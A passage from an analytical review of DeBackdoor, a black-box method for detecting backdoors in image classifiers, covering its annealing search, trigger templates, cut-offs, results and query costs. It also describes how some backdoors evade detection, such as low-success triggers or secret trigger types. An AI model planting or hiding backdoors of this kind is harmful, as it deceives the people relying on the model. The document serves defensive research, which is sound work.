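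Raw scores seem more likely than percentage points. Using percentage points at λ = 0.6 is equivalent to using ordinary probabilities at λ = 60, which makes the step very steep, and Popovic and colleagues found that steep steps hurt detection. With raw scores, a rise in the target label's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 would lift an image's score from about 0.004 to 0.06, enough to guide the early search. An inspector who sees only probabilities could still calculate the difference between two raw scores, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Popovic and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who wants to apply the 95% cut-off should check the scale there instead of relying on the printed formula.

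Taken literally at λ = 0.6, the formula would make the step function almost a straight line, with a slope between 0.137 and 0.150. cASR would then rank triggers almost exactly by their average margin, much like the objective in CLIP-Inspector.

### Simulated annealing

DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing to improve a trigger without gradients. The method imitates a solid that cools slowly enough to settle into its lowest-energy arrangement (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992, *Simulated Annealing*). For one target label, the search runs as follows.

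1. Start from a random trigger that fits the search template.
2. Make a random change to produce a neighbouring trigger. For a patch, this can mean changing a pixel inside it, moving it or altering its shape.
3. Compute the cASR of the current trigger and of the neighbour on a small batch of clean images.
4. If the neighbour scores higher, adopt it. If it doesn't, adopt it anyway with probability p.
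5. Lower the temperature T, which controls p, and return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

The standard rule for annealing is p = exp(−d/T), where d is the drop in the score. Small drops are therefore more likely to be acceptable than large ones, and both become less acceptable as T falls. DeBackdoor sets the temperature to

T = ε·(1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where k is the current step, s is the total number of steps and ε controls the speed of cooling. When s is much larger than ε, the second fraction hardly matters at first, and T is roughly ε/(k + ε). It starts below 1 and falls to about a half by step ε. The second fraction brings T down to exactly 0 at the last step.

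The table uses s = 10,000, the number of steps in most of the experiments, and ε = 10, which is only illustrative.

| Step | Temperature | Chance of accepting a drop of 0.02 in cASR | Chance of accepting a drop of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.090 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.0089 | 11% | under 0.0001% |
| 5,000 | 0.0010 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

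At first, the search accepts almost any change. With these settings, after about a tenth of the steps, it rejects nearly all changes that noticeably lower the score. From then on, it is close to hill climbing, which accepts only improvements.

Hill climbing can get stuck. Suppose a patch can occupy five positions in a row, with cASRs of 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.60 and 0.96, and can move one position at a time. From the first position, the only move lowers the score, so hill climbing stays there and never finds the fifth. Annealing can reach the fifth position by accepting drops of 0.05 and 0.03. If the search proposes both moves around step 100, the chance that it accepts both is exp(−0.08/0.090), or about 41%. Around step 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 8,000.

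Annealing sometimes replaces a good trigger with a worse one, so Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis advise recording the best candidate seen so far. Popovic and colleagues' published algorithm keeps only the current trigger. The current trigger is probably almost as good as the best one by the end of a run, when the temperature is close to zero, but storing the best one takes very little extra memory or computation.

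### What the convergence theorems require

Popovic and colleagues say that simulated annealing is mathematically guaranteed to find the best trigger if it runs for enough steps, even when there are many local optima. They give this as one reason a black-box search can outperform methods with full access to the model. Such theorems exist, but they do not cover the paper's algorithm.

One kind of theorem requires very slow cooling. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, considered temperatures of the form

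T = c / ln(1 + t)

where t is the step number and c is a constant. He proved that the chance of being at a best solution approaches 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest trap. For a trigger search, the depth of a trap is the total drop in cASR that the search must accept to get out and reach something better. In the patch example, it is 0.08.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the reason for this condition. At temperature T, an attempt to leave a trap of depth d succeeds with probability roughly exp(−d/T). The search is sure never to get permanently stuck only if it can keep escaping, which requires these probabilities to add up to infinity. With c = d, the probability at step t is 1/(1 + t), and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. With a smaller c, the terms shrink faster and the sum is finite.

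DeBackdoor cools much faster than this. Its temperature at step k is at most ε/(k + ε), so the escape probability is at most exp(−d·(k + ε)/ε). These bounds form a geometric series, so the sum of the escape probabilities is finite for any fixed ε, however long the search runs. In practice the search often finds an excellent trigger, but Hajek's theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Cooling slowly enough would often be impractical. Hajek's schedule would take about 3,000 steps to lower the temperature to 0.01 if the deepest trap had a depth of 0.08, and about 485 million steps if it had a depth of 0.2. An inspector doesn't know how deep the traps are, so she can't tell which schedule she needs.

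Another kind of convergence theorem puts the condition on the random changes. *Convergence theorems for a class of simulated annealing algorithms on ℝ* (Bélisle, 1992), which Popovic and colleagues cite, studies searches in which a single step can land near any point of the search space, with a probability that never falls below some minimum. A DeBackdoor patch search instead moves to a neighbour, for instance by changing one pixel, so most triggers are many steps away. The inspector could meet the condition by occasionally proposing a new random trigger. But the resulting guarantee would be little evidence of efficiency, since random guessing would also find a good trigger eventually. Popovic and colleagues also cite a paper on image segmentation for their convergence guarantee, presumably by mistake.

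Even a valid guarantee would have little practical value. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the constants in the known bounds are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so we cannot conclude from them that annealing is better than trying every solution. For very long runs, a purely random walk even has a better guarantee than annealing. They also found no convincing theoretical reason to lower the temperature during the search instead of keeping it constant.

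One example is encouraging for problems with many separate parts. It involves N independent choices with three options each, so there are 3^N combinations. With a suitable temperature, annealing finds the best combination in a time that grows polynomially with N, which is faster than exhaustive search or repeated hill climbing from random starts. Annealing does well because a poor solution has many routes to a better one. A trigger patch might have the same advantage if many of its pixels can be improved separately, but this is a guess.

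Annealing had mixed results in the practical tests that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis reviewed. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, it consistently did better than repeated simple local improvement but worse than a specialised algorithm. On the problem of dividing a network into two parts, the quality of the result varied by up to 10% depending on the cooling schedule.

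The case for annealing in DeBackdoor is empirical. Popovic and colleagues think AEVA and B3D do worse partly because they get stuck in local optima, as hill climbing can. Their ablation study shows how detection varies with the number of annealing steps, but doesn't compare DeBackdoor with a hill-climbing version.

### Search templates

Annealing needs only a way to generate a random trigger, a way to change it slightly and a way to apply it to an image. The inspector can therefore switch from one kind of trigger to another without changing the rest of the method. Popovic and colleagues describe four templates in detail.

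The patch template uses the formula from Neural Cleanse, (1 − m)·x + m·p, with a mask value of 0 or 1 for each pixel. The search covers the patch's position, size, shape and pattern.

The blended template applies the same formula to the whole image, and each pixel's mask value can range from −1 to 1. A negative value pushes the pixel away from the pattern. With a grey pixel of 0.5 and a white pattern value of 1, a mask value of 0.1 brightens the pixel to 0.55, and −0.1 darkens it to 0.45. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the search has to set 3,072 pattern values and 1,024 mask values, although many combinations have the same effect.

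The warped template describes the process that bends the image instead of the resulting pixels. The attack in WaNet builds a warp in these steps:

1. Choose a small control grid with k rows and k columns, where k is 3, 4, 5 or 6. (This k has nothing to do with the step number in annealing.)
2. Give each point of the grid a random horizontal and vertical displacement between −1 and 1.
3. Normalise the displacements and multiply them by a strength.
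4. Interpolate between the grid points to get a displacement for every pixel, and clip the result.

DeBackdoor searches over the 2k² numbers in the control grid. That is between 18 and 72 numbers, far fewer than the thousands of values in a blended trigger. The search treats each candidate grid as a single trigger, so DeBackdoor can handle this sample-specific attack if the inspector knows the general process behind it. In the experiments, the inspector knew it well, because the attackers drew k from the same four values that the search tried.

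The learned-noise template is only an approximation. LIRA, the attack that Popovic and colleagues tested, uses a network to generate the noise, and searching through all possible networks would be much harder than searching through control grids. DeBackdoor instead looks for a single fixed noise pattern, using the blended template with a tighter limit on how much the image may change. This works because a model trained to respond to the varying noise usually also responds to some fixed pattern, which Popovic and colleagues call a byproduct of the attack.

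DeBackdoor also lists filters among the generic templates but does not give a search space for them. The blended template cannot reproduce every filter exactly. For example, a photographic negative turns each pixel value x into 1 − x. This would require a mask value of 2 and a pattern value of 0.5, but the template allows mask values only up to 1.

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which checks for a list of known threats. However, a template can also detect attacks it wasn't designed for. For example, the patch template detected backdoors in which another network generated many different patches and put them in random places.

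### One search per label or per pair of labels

Like Neural Cleanse, DeBackdoor runs a separate search for every label, but the inspector judges each result on its own. The method therefore works even with only two labels or with many backdoored labels. But the more labels there are, the more likely a clean model is to have a naturally effective trigger for at least one of them, and the 95% cut-off doesn't become stricter to account for this.

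For all-to-all attacks, DeBackdoor searches each pair of source and target classes separately and uses the highest cASR among the pairs as the model's score. This requires the inspector to know the true class of each image, and if a small set of images is spread over many classes, each search has only a few images.

This version should also give clean models higher scores. For any trigger and target label, the cASR over all images is the average of the cASRs for each class, weighted by the number of images in the class, so at least one class must score as high as the average. Classes that are naturally similar may add to the problem, as they did when Xiang and colleagues searched pairs of classes.

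Yet Popovic and colleagues report the same average scores for clean models in the all-to-one and all-to-all tests, to one decimal place, on all three datasets and for both warped triggers and learned noise. They seem to have reused the clean models' scores from the ordinary search. If so, the all-to-all results do not show how often the pairwise version would flag a clean model.

### The 95% cut-off

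DeBackdoor normally flags a model if the search finds a trigger with a cASR above 95%. A cASR that high requires an ordinary ASR above 90% on the same images, whatever the value of λ. This is because an image that does not receive the target label has a margin of zero or less, so it scores at most 0.5. If the ASR is a, the cASR is therefore at most a + (1 − a)/2.

The reverse is not true, because a trigger can succeed on every image and still miss the cut-off if it succeeds only narrowly. With probability margins and λ = 20, a trigger with a margin of 0.1 on every image has an ASR of 100% but a cASR of 88%. To reach 95%, the margin would have to be about 0.15. The cut-off thus reflects both how often a trigger works and how confidently the model responds, and the confidence required depends on the unknown scale of λ.

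Popovic and colleagues describe two situations in which 95% is the wrong cut-off. In one, the limit on the trigger is so loose that even clean models fail the test.

The other is a template that only approximates the attacker's trigger. Both backdoored and clean models then score lower. For all-to-one attacks with learned noise on CIFAR-10, backdoored models had an average cASR of 75.0% and clean ones 15.8%. The two groups are far apart, but a typical backdoored model would fall below a 95% cut-off and be classified as clean. Popovic and colleagues recommend a lower cut-off in such cases.

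Choosing that lower cut-off is difficult for a developer with a single model, because it depends on what clean models score with the same template and limit, and those scores vary a lot. On MNIST, clean models averaged 48.1% in the search for warped triggers and 16.0% in the search for learned noise. She could use the other labels of her own model as a reference, but, as with the outlier test, most of them would need to have no backdoor.

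## DeBackdoor's results by trigger size and type

Popovic and colleagues describe DeBackdoor's detection as almost perfect, and most of their results support this. The exceptions are large patches on small images, some attacks on traffic-sign models, and learned noise. For learned noise, DeBackdoor ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but its usual 95% cut-off would miss many of the backdoored ones.

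### The test models

The tests used three collections of image classifiers:

- 2,000 models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, with patch and blended triggers.
- 1,700 models that Popovic and colleagues trained using other researchers' attack code, with warps, learned noise, and attacks that involve several triggers or several models.
- Another 1,700 models that they trained using the code from *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), with patches, overlays, filters and a natural object as triggers. FreeEagle is itself a detector, which needs a model's parameters but no images.

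The challenge's organisers made their backdoors hard to detect. According to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), they started from clean networks and penalised changes that would make the backdoored ones look different. They also trained each network to ignore incorrect triggers because, according to the challenge's web page, *Tracks*, random patterns often activate an ordinary backdoor. An inspector can then detect the backdoor by applying such patterns and checking whether the predictions are concentrated on a few labels.

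These precautions worked against older detectors. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.737, MNTD 0.634 and ABS 0.629. The best entry, however, reached 0.9998. It used a classifier trained on simple statistics of each layer's parameters, taken from labelled clean and backdoored models.

Popovic and colleagues report that DeBackdoor beat AEVA, B3D, those three older detectors and all 39 submissions on each of the challenge's three tasks: detecting backdoors, naming the target label and locating the patch. The detection claim is hard to reconcile with their own AUROC of 0.9 for patches on MNIST. The challenge's test set contains 500 backdoored and 500 clean models, which form 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. An AUROC of 0.9998 puts about 50 of those pairs in the wrong order. DeBackdoor's MNIST result covers 62 backdoored and 125 clean models, or 7,750 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9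 puts 775 of them in the wrong order. Even if every other pair were in the right order, the overall AUROC would be about 0.997. The detection claim could still be true if the overall comparison scored the models differently.

The claim about target labels is better supported. DeBackdoor identified the correct label for every model except some of the MNIST models with patches, where its accuracy was 94.4%. In a test set with 125 models per group, that is 7 errors in 1,000 models, or 99.3% accuracy overall, compared with 98.6% for the best entry.

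A difference of 0.003 in AUROC matters little. The winning entry needed 1,000 labelled models and access to the suspect model's parameters, whereas DeBackdoor needs only the suspect model's outputs and some clean images.

### Patch size

For patches, DeBackdoor's AUROC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, and 0.9 on MNIST. Popovic and colleagues attribute the lower MNIST score to patch size. The largest patches are 10×10 pixels, or 12.8% of a 28×28 MNIST picture, which is enough to redraw a digit. With patches this large, the search can change the predicted label even in a clean model. The patches it found for clean MNIST models clustered in the middle of the picture, where the digit is.

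The inspector limits the size of the patch before the search starts, without knowing how large the attacker's trigger is. The table uses invented scores to illustrate why this matters.

| Largest patch allowed | Share of an MNIST picture | cASR for a clean model | cASR for a model with a 5×5 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.1% | 20% | 60% |
| 5×5 | 3.2% | 45% | 99% |
| 10×10 | 12.8% | 97% | 100% |

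Both models pass the 95% cut-off test with the tightest size limit and fail it with the loosest. An inspector could tell them apart only with the middle limit, but might then miss an attacker's 10×10 trigger unless the backdoor also responded to a smaller one. Loose limits caused the same problem in the real experiments, where the best trigger's success rate on clean MNIST models approached 100%.

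A 10×10 patch covers 9.8% of the 32×32 images in the other datasets, so DeBackdoor's perfect scores apply to patches of up to about a tenth of the image. That is twice the relative size at which AEVA began to fail on TinyImageNet. It is about half the size at which Neural Cleanse failed in its inventors' tests on traffic signs, although those tests used plain white squares and models that nobody had tried to disguise.

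An inspector could run the search with several limits on patch size and record the smallest patch that reaches 95%. This would combine DeBackdoor's test with the idea behind Neural Cleanse, that an unusually small change is enough to alter a backdoored model's prediction. She would still have to decide how small a patch is suspicious for her kind of image.

### Naturally vulnerable classes

All of DeBackdoor's wrong target labels on MNIST involved the digit 8. A patch of extra strokes can make other handwritten digits look like an 8, much as lighting all seven segments of a calculator display turns any digit into an 8.

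Popovic and colleagues found similar classes in other datasets. When they searched clean models, the strongest trigger tended to be for one particular label: class 75 in CIFAR-100, class 11 in the traffic signs and class 8 in MNIST. Such weaknesses in clean models are called natural backdoors. In backdoored models, the strongest triggers' labels were spread evenly, because the attacks had chosen their targets at random and the search usually found them.

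A developer with one model sees only one result, so she can't check whether the same label keeps coming up. A strong trigger for 8 in her digit recogniser is weaker evidence of an attack than a strong trigger for 1. The patch's position is another clue, since a patch on top of the digit may just redraw it, although an attacker could put the trigger there too.

An attacker could exploit a natural backdoor as well as a planted one, so the developer may want to repair or reject the model in either case. But if she rejects every digit recogniser in which a large patch can produce an 8, she may have no model left to use.

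### Blended and filter triggers

On the challenge's models, DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 for blended triggers on all four datasets. The results vary more on the models trained with FreeEagle's code. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of backdoored models detected by DeBackdoor, FreeEagle and Neural Cleanse, in that order. ImageNet-R is a set of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet-R | MNIST |
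|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all-to-one | 100 / 98 / 90 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 75 | 100 / 97 / 83 |
| Blended, all-to-one | 90 / 73 / 70 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 86 / 68 | 100 / 81 / 90 |
| Filter, all-to-one | 100 / 85 / 13 | 96 / 100 / 51 | 100 / 99 / 23 | 97 / 79 / 32 |
| Patch, one-to-one | 88 / 71 / 7 | 100 / 89 / 21 | 100 / 74 / 0 | 100 / 78 / 23 |
| Blended, one-to-one | 97 / 72 / 2 | 76 / 76 / 33 | 100 / 73 / 0 | 97 / 70 / 13 |
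| Filter, one-to-one | 100 / 74 / 2 | 74 / 84 / 4 | 100 / 78 / 0 | 100 / 72 / 28 |

Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for the other detectors from the FreeEagle paper instead of rerunning them. The detectors were therefore not all tested on the same models, although the same code produced the models, and differences of a few percentage points mean little. The largest differences are too big to explain this way. Neural Cleanse, which looks for one patch that works on every image, detected at most a third of the one-to-one attacks.

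DeBackdoor detected more backdoors than FreeEagle in 20 of the 24 settings. The other four are all traffic-sign models with blended or filter triggers. DeBackdoor did worst on one-to-one attacks on traffic-sign models, where it missed 24% of the backdoored models with blended triggers and 26% of those with filter triggers. These attacks are harder to search for because 43 classes give 1,806 possible pairs of source and target labels. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since DeBackdoor detected every one-to-one patch attack on the same kind of network.

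The MNIST filter is a photographic negative, which DeBackdoor's blended template can't reproduce exactly. DeBackdoor still detected 97% of the all-to-one attacks and 100% of the one-to-one attacks. The search may have found a substitute for the filter, which would suggest that the method can cope with unfamiliar filters. It may instead have used a separate filter template, and if that template contained the attacker's own filter, the test would have been much easier.

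False positive rates were at most 4% for DeBackdoor and 5% for the other two detectors. Many of the other detectors' rates are exactly 5%, which suggests that their thresholds were set to stay within that limit. An inspector needs clean models to set a threshold this way.

### A natural object as the trigger

DeBackdoor detected every model that mislabelled rams in green meadows and flagged none of the clean ones. FreeEagle detected 62% of the backdoored models and ABS detected 31%. ANP, which looks for neurons that react abnormally to disturbance, detected 10%. STRIP, which checks incoming images after the system is running, detected 8%. Neural Cleanse and the data-free version of the TrojanNet detector detected none.

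This is a surprisingly good result for a search without a template for meadows. Popovic and colleagues don't say which template they used. An overlay that added grassy texture to a picture of a ram might have been enough to activate the backdoor, but that is a guess. The test involved only one object, one source class and one dataset. Berta and colleagues' semantic backdoors, on which K-Arm did poorly, would be another useful test.

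### Attacks with several triggers or several models

One of the attacks, MMS-BD, backdoors two to ten models so that each responds to the trigger in a different position. The attacker can then choose which model to fool by moving the trigger. DeBackdoor and the comparison methods detected these backdoors well, which is unsurprising because each model has an ordinary small patch trigger and a single target label.

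Another attack, c-BaN, uses a network to generate patches that vary from image to image and appear in random places. Popovic and colleagues planted between two and ten of these triggers in each model. DeBackdoor's patch template detected the attack regardless of the number of triggers, while the comparison methods tended to do better with more triggers. They suggest that more triggers leave a larger footprint, and that a detector needs to find only one of several target labels. But the paper's appendix describes these attacks as all-to-one, with a single target label.

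The trend is also the opposite of the one Guo, Li and Liu found in AEVA's original tests, where accuracy fell as more fixed patches shared a target label. Patches that move around may be easier to detect because the model has to respond to them in many positions, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Warps, learned noise and the limits of a perfect ranking

DeBackdoor detected both warped triggers (WaNet) and learned noise (LIRA) with an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and MNIST, in all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. B3D and AEVA largely failed on warped triggers but did better on learned noise.

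The average scores look less uniform. Each cell gives the average cASR for clean models, then for backdoored ones, as percentages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, all-to-one | 28.8 / 99.9 | 46.9 / 99.8 | 48.1 / 99.9 |
| Warp, all-to-all | 28.8 / 97.8 | 46.9 / 99.7 | 48.1 / 99.5 |
| Learned noise, all-to-one | 15.8 / 75.0 | 10.2 / 93.4 | 16.0 / 98.6 |
| Learned noise, all-to-all | 15.8 / 67.8 | 10.2 / 59.3 | 16.0 / 97.5 |

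AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If three clean models score 12%, 16% and 19%, and three backdoored ones score 68%, 75% and 82%, the AUROC is 1, but a 95% cut-off misses all three backdoors.

The averages in the table are enough to show that this happened to some extent. Take the all-to-one attack with learned noise on CIFAR-10. A perfect ranking means that every backdoored model scored above every clean one, and so above the clean average of 15.8%. Let f be the share of backdoored models that scored above 95%. The average of 75.0% must then satisfy

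95·f + 15.8·(1 − f) ≤ 75.0

so f is at most 0.75. The 95% cut-off would therefore miss at least a quarter of these models, and it could miss nearly all of them if their scores were close to the average. The same calculation for all-to-all attacks gives a minimum of 34% missed on CIFAR-10 and 42% on traffic signs.

For warps, the 95% cut-off works much better. Popovic and colleagues say that any cut-off between 49% and 99% would classify every model correctly on all three datasets, but that range seems to describe the all-to-one averages, not the individual models. The all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 average 97.8%, so at least one must score below 99%, and a 99% cut-off would miss it. A 49% cut-off would work on MNIST only if all the clean models scored very close to their average of 48.1%.

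### Setting a cut-off with only one model

A cut-off below 95% would catch more of the learned-noise backdoors, but the developer would need a separate cut-off for each template and each kind of image.

Researchers already apply the 95% rule flexibly. Riaz and Yu count two backdoors below that threshold as detected: an ordinary CIFAR-10 backdoor with a cASR of 0.91 and an MNIST backdoor with learned noise at 0.92.

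One way to set a cut-off from a single model is to compare its labels with each other. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, describe a detector called MM-BD that does this with another statistic. Applied to cASR, the procedure would be:

1. Run the search for every label and set aside the highest score.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the remaining scores, on the assumption that they come from clean labels.
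3. Calculate how likely it is that the highest of that many clean scores would be as high as the one set aside.
4. Flag the model if the probability is below 5%.

The third step adjusts for the number of labels. If a single clean label had a 0.5% chance of reaching a given score, the chance that at least one of ten labels reached it would be about 5%. This test would raise an alarm for a model in which nine labels score between 10% and 20% and the tenth scores 75%, but the 95% cut-off would not.

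However, DeBackdoor would then share the weaknesses of Neural Cleanse's outlier test when many labels have backdoors or there are only two labels. A naturally vulnerable class could also stand out in a clean model. The developer could use both tests and treat a model as suspicious if it fails either, but this would cause more false alarms.

She could instead use the scores of public models that do the same job as a reference, but those models must be clean and similar enough to hers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, shows the risk of a poor match. A threshold based on one training recipe wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. The inspector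 can't apply the same correction to cASR, because it is computed from a model's outputs.

The developer could also decide how much damage she would tolerate. If the search finds a barely visible pattern that makes the model misclassify three-quarters of her traffic signs, she has good reason to reject the model, even if she can't tell whether anyone planted a backdoor. This approach requires no reference models. But she should measure the recovered trigger's ordinary ASR, because cASR also reflects the model's confidence, and she should do so on images that the search did not use. A strict limit will also exclude some clean models.

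### Why the recovered triggers work but look different

The patches that DeBackdoor recovered on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, like those on CIFAR-10, barely resembled the attackers' textures. The average cosine similarity was 0.04 on CIFAR-100 and 0.03 on traffic signs, compared with about 0.01 for random textures. MNIST was an exception, at 0.84, and Popovic and colleagues don't explain why.

The recovered patches work because backdoored models also respond to patterns that the attacker didn't choose. This is surprising for the challenge's models, which the organisers had trained to ignore incorrect triggers. Mazeika and colleagues expected that training to make the true trigger easier to identify. The models probably still respond to other patterns because the training covers only a sample of incorrect triggers, while the search tries thousands of candidates and keeps refining the ones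 that work.

Finding the position of a patch is also difficult. The challenge scored each prediction by dividing the area that the real and predicted patches share by the total area they cover. If two 6×6 patches overlap in a 3×6 strip, they share 18 pixels and cover 54, so the score is 33%. The best entry averaged 28.4%, and Neural Cleanse averaged 6.6%. Popovic and colleagues report that DeBackdoor did better than both.

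Sample-specific attacks might seem safe from a search for a single pattern, but their patterns can have something in common. Suppose a noise generator changes four pixels of three images as follows:

| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second | +3 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | +3 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three patterns are different, but a network can learn the attacker's rule by responding to the first pixel alone. A fixed pattern that brightens only that pixel then activates the backdoor in any image. Real learned noise is more complicated, and DeBackdoor's average score of 75.0% on CIFAR-10 suggests that a fixed pattern reproduces only part of its effect.

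The results for B3D and AEVA support this explanation. Neither method can describe noise that changes with the image, yet both did better on learned noise than on warps. Popovic and colleagues conclude that learned-noise attacks leave more fixed triggers behind. DeBackdoor doesn't depend on fixed triggers to detect warps, because its template describes the warp itself.

### Unknown triggers and watermarks

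DeBackdoor can miss a new kind of attack if none of its templates resembles the trigger. Popovic and colleagues acknowledge this but say an inspector can easily add a template once the attack is known. They also note that the existing patch template detected the MMS-BD and c-BaN attacks. Their reply is reasonable for published attacks, but it doesn't help a developer whose supplier has invented a trigger and kept it secret.

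Adding templates also gives a clean model more chances to be wrongly flagged. In the tests on warps and learned noise, the search used settings suited to the attack. Someone inspecting a model in practice doesn't know which attack to expect, so they have to run every template. If each of four searches wrongly flagged 4% of clean models, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 15%.

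Two findings from 2026 show that a low score does not prove that a model is clean. Riaz and Yu found that backdoors designed to have a low ASR score close to clean models. Yang and colleagues found that DeBackdoor gave one fine-grained trigger a cASR of 7% or less.

Watermarks cause the opposite problem, because a mark the owner added deliberately behaves like a backdoor. Popovic and colleagues let the inspector decide whether such a trigger is acceptable. She could ask the supplier to disclose any watermark before the search, then check whether it explains the trigger she finds. Even a disclosed watermark can be dangerous, since anyone who knows it can use it to change the model's answer.

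## How many clean images and queries the search needs

In most of their experiments, Popovic and colleagues ran DeBackdoor with 32 clean images and 10,000 search steps per label. They chose these settings in an ablation study. Larger batches of images raised both the AUROC and the running time, and the researchers judged 32 images enough. For warps and learned noise, 1,000 steps were enough.

The researchers used a less favourable batch size when they varied the number of steps, and they shortened the search when they varied the number of images, as they did for λ. A full-length search might therefore rank the models perfectly with fewer than 32 images.

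### What a search costs

Scoring one candidate trigger on 32 images takes 32 model runs, so 10,000 steps take 320,000 runs per label. The published algorithm also rescores the current trigger at every step, which would double the total, but an inspector who uses the same images throughout can reuse the earlier score instead.

Popovic and colleagues measured these times, in seconds per label, on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017.

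| Trigger type | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 66 | 60 | 16 |
| Blended | 53 | 49 | 14 |
| Warp | 18 | 15 | 6 |
| Learned noise | 9 | 5 | 2 |

A patch search over all 43 traffic-sign labels therefore takes about 43 minutes. Someone who doesn't know which trigger to expect has to run all four searches, which takes about an hour and a half. The searches for different labels are independent, so they can run in parallel on several processors.

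Searching pairs of classes is much slower. At 60 seconds each, the 1,806 source-target pairs of a traffic-sign model would take about 30 hours. The developer would also need many more images, because 32 from each of the 43 classes comes to 1,376.

The times also assume that the model runs on the inspector's own hardware. The patch search on traffic signs runs the model about 13.8 million times. This would take 38 hours through a web interface that answers 100 queries a second, and would cost about $13,800 at a tenth of a cent per query. A dishonest supplier who operates the interface could also notice the inspection.

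### What 32 images can show

With 32 images, each image changes the ordinary attack success rate by about 3 percentage points. A trigger that works on 30 images scores 93.8% and one that works on 31 scores 96.9%, so a trigger must work on at least 31 to pass a 95% cut-off. The table gives the chance that a trigger chosen in advance passes, for different true success rates over all images of that kind.

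| True success rate | Chance of passing with 32 images | Chance of passing with 300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 52% | 46% |
| 90% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.7% | practically zero |

A trigger whose true rate is exactly at the cut-off passes about half the time, however many images the inspector uses, but more images help her distinguish it from one with a true rate of 90%. The continuous version of the success rate has similar sampling error when most margins are large, because each image then scores close to 0 or 1.

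This uncertainty matters little when clean and backdoored models have very different scores. A trigger with a true success rate of 50% would work on at least 31 of 32 images less than once in 100 million tries. That helps explain how DeBackdoor could rank models so well with so few images. The uncertainty matters much more to a developer who has only one model to judge and sees it score 93% or 97%.

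### Why the winning trigger's score is too high

The table applies to a trigger chosen before anyone looks at the 32 images. A search tries thousands of triggers on those images and keeps one that did well, partly because it works on images in general and partly by chance.

Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 unrelated triggers, each with a true success rate of 80%. Each has a 0.7% chance of passing the 95% cut-off, so about seven will pass. If she reports the best one, she will probably claim a success rate of at least 97%, even though its true rate is 80%.

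Each of DeBackdoor's candidates is a small variation on the last, so there are fewer independent chances for a candidate to score well by luck. But the search also keeps changes that happen to help on these particular images, and such gains can accumulate. A blended trigger on a small colour image has more than 4,000 adjustable values, which leaves plenty of room to overfit to 32 images. In the extreme case, a search on a single image tends to find adversarial noise.

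The main danger is a false alarm, because the search can find a trigger that seems to work better on a clean model than it really does. Popovic and colleagues' results suggest that this effect was often harmless, since clean CIFAR-10 models scored low in the searches for warps and learned noise, even after thousands of attempts to fit the images. The risk is greater when clean models already score highly, as with large patches on MNIST, or when the inspector lowers the cut-off to catch learned noise.

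The inspector can remove the bias by fixing the trigger after the search and measuring its success rate on images that the search never used. If it works on 32 out of 32 fresh images, she can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 91%. To claim a rate above 95% with the same confidence, she needs 59 successes out of 59. This check adds very few queries to the search, but she can't keep reusing the same images. If a trigger fails and she searches again until one passes, she may select a trigger that passes by chance, which biases the check as well.

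Popovic and colleagues do not describe a check of this kind. They report the score from the search, so it may overstate how well a recovered trigger works on other images. *CLIP-Inspector* does measure each recovered trigger's success rate on a separate set of images.

### Other evidence on the number of images

Sun and Kolter noted in 2023 that researchers had rarely studied how many images a trigger search needs. The available results vary with the detector:

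- *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) tested a detector with 5 to 100 clean images per class. Its accuracy exceeded 80% with 10 per class and levelled off above 25.
- *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) tested 45 backdoored and 45 clean two-class models. With only two images per class, its detector caught about 80% of the attacks and falsely flagged fewer than 10% of the clean models.
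- In *CLIP-Inspector*, the recovered trigger for the attacker's label had an average success rate of 95% with 1,000 images, 89% with 500 and 60% with 100. With 100 images, the rate ranged from 1% on one dataset to 100% on another.

The search probably needs fewer images than the CLIP-Inspector figures suggest. It goes through the images once, in batches of 32, so it takes 32 steps with 1,000 images, 16 with 500 and only 4 with 100. In another of the paper's experiments, the search used all 1,000 images in batches of 64, which again gave it 16 steps, and the average success rate was 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 images. The fall from 95% with 1,000 images to 89% with 500 may therefore come mostly from the shorter search. An inspector with 100 images could go through them several times, but would then have to watch for overfitting.

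### How many queries random guessing needs

In October 2026, Hwang and Seok published a theoretical study of how many queries it takes to find any working trigger. A query applies one candidate trigger to one image and returns the model's predicted label. The searcher knows the target label and the list of permitted candidates, and may do unlimited computation between queries.

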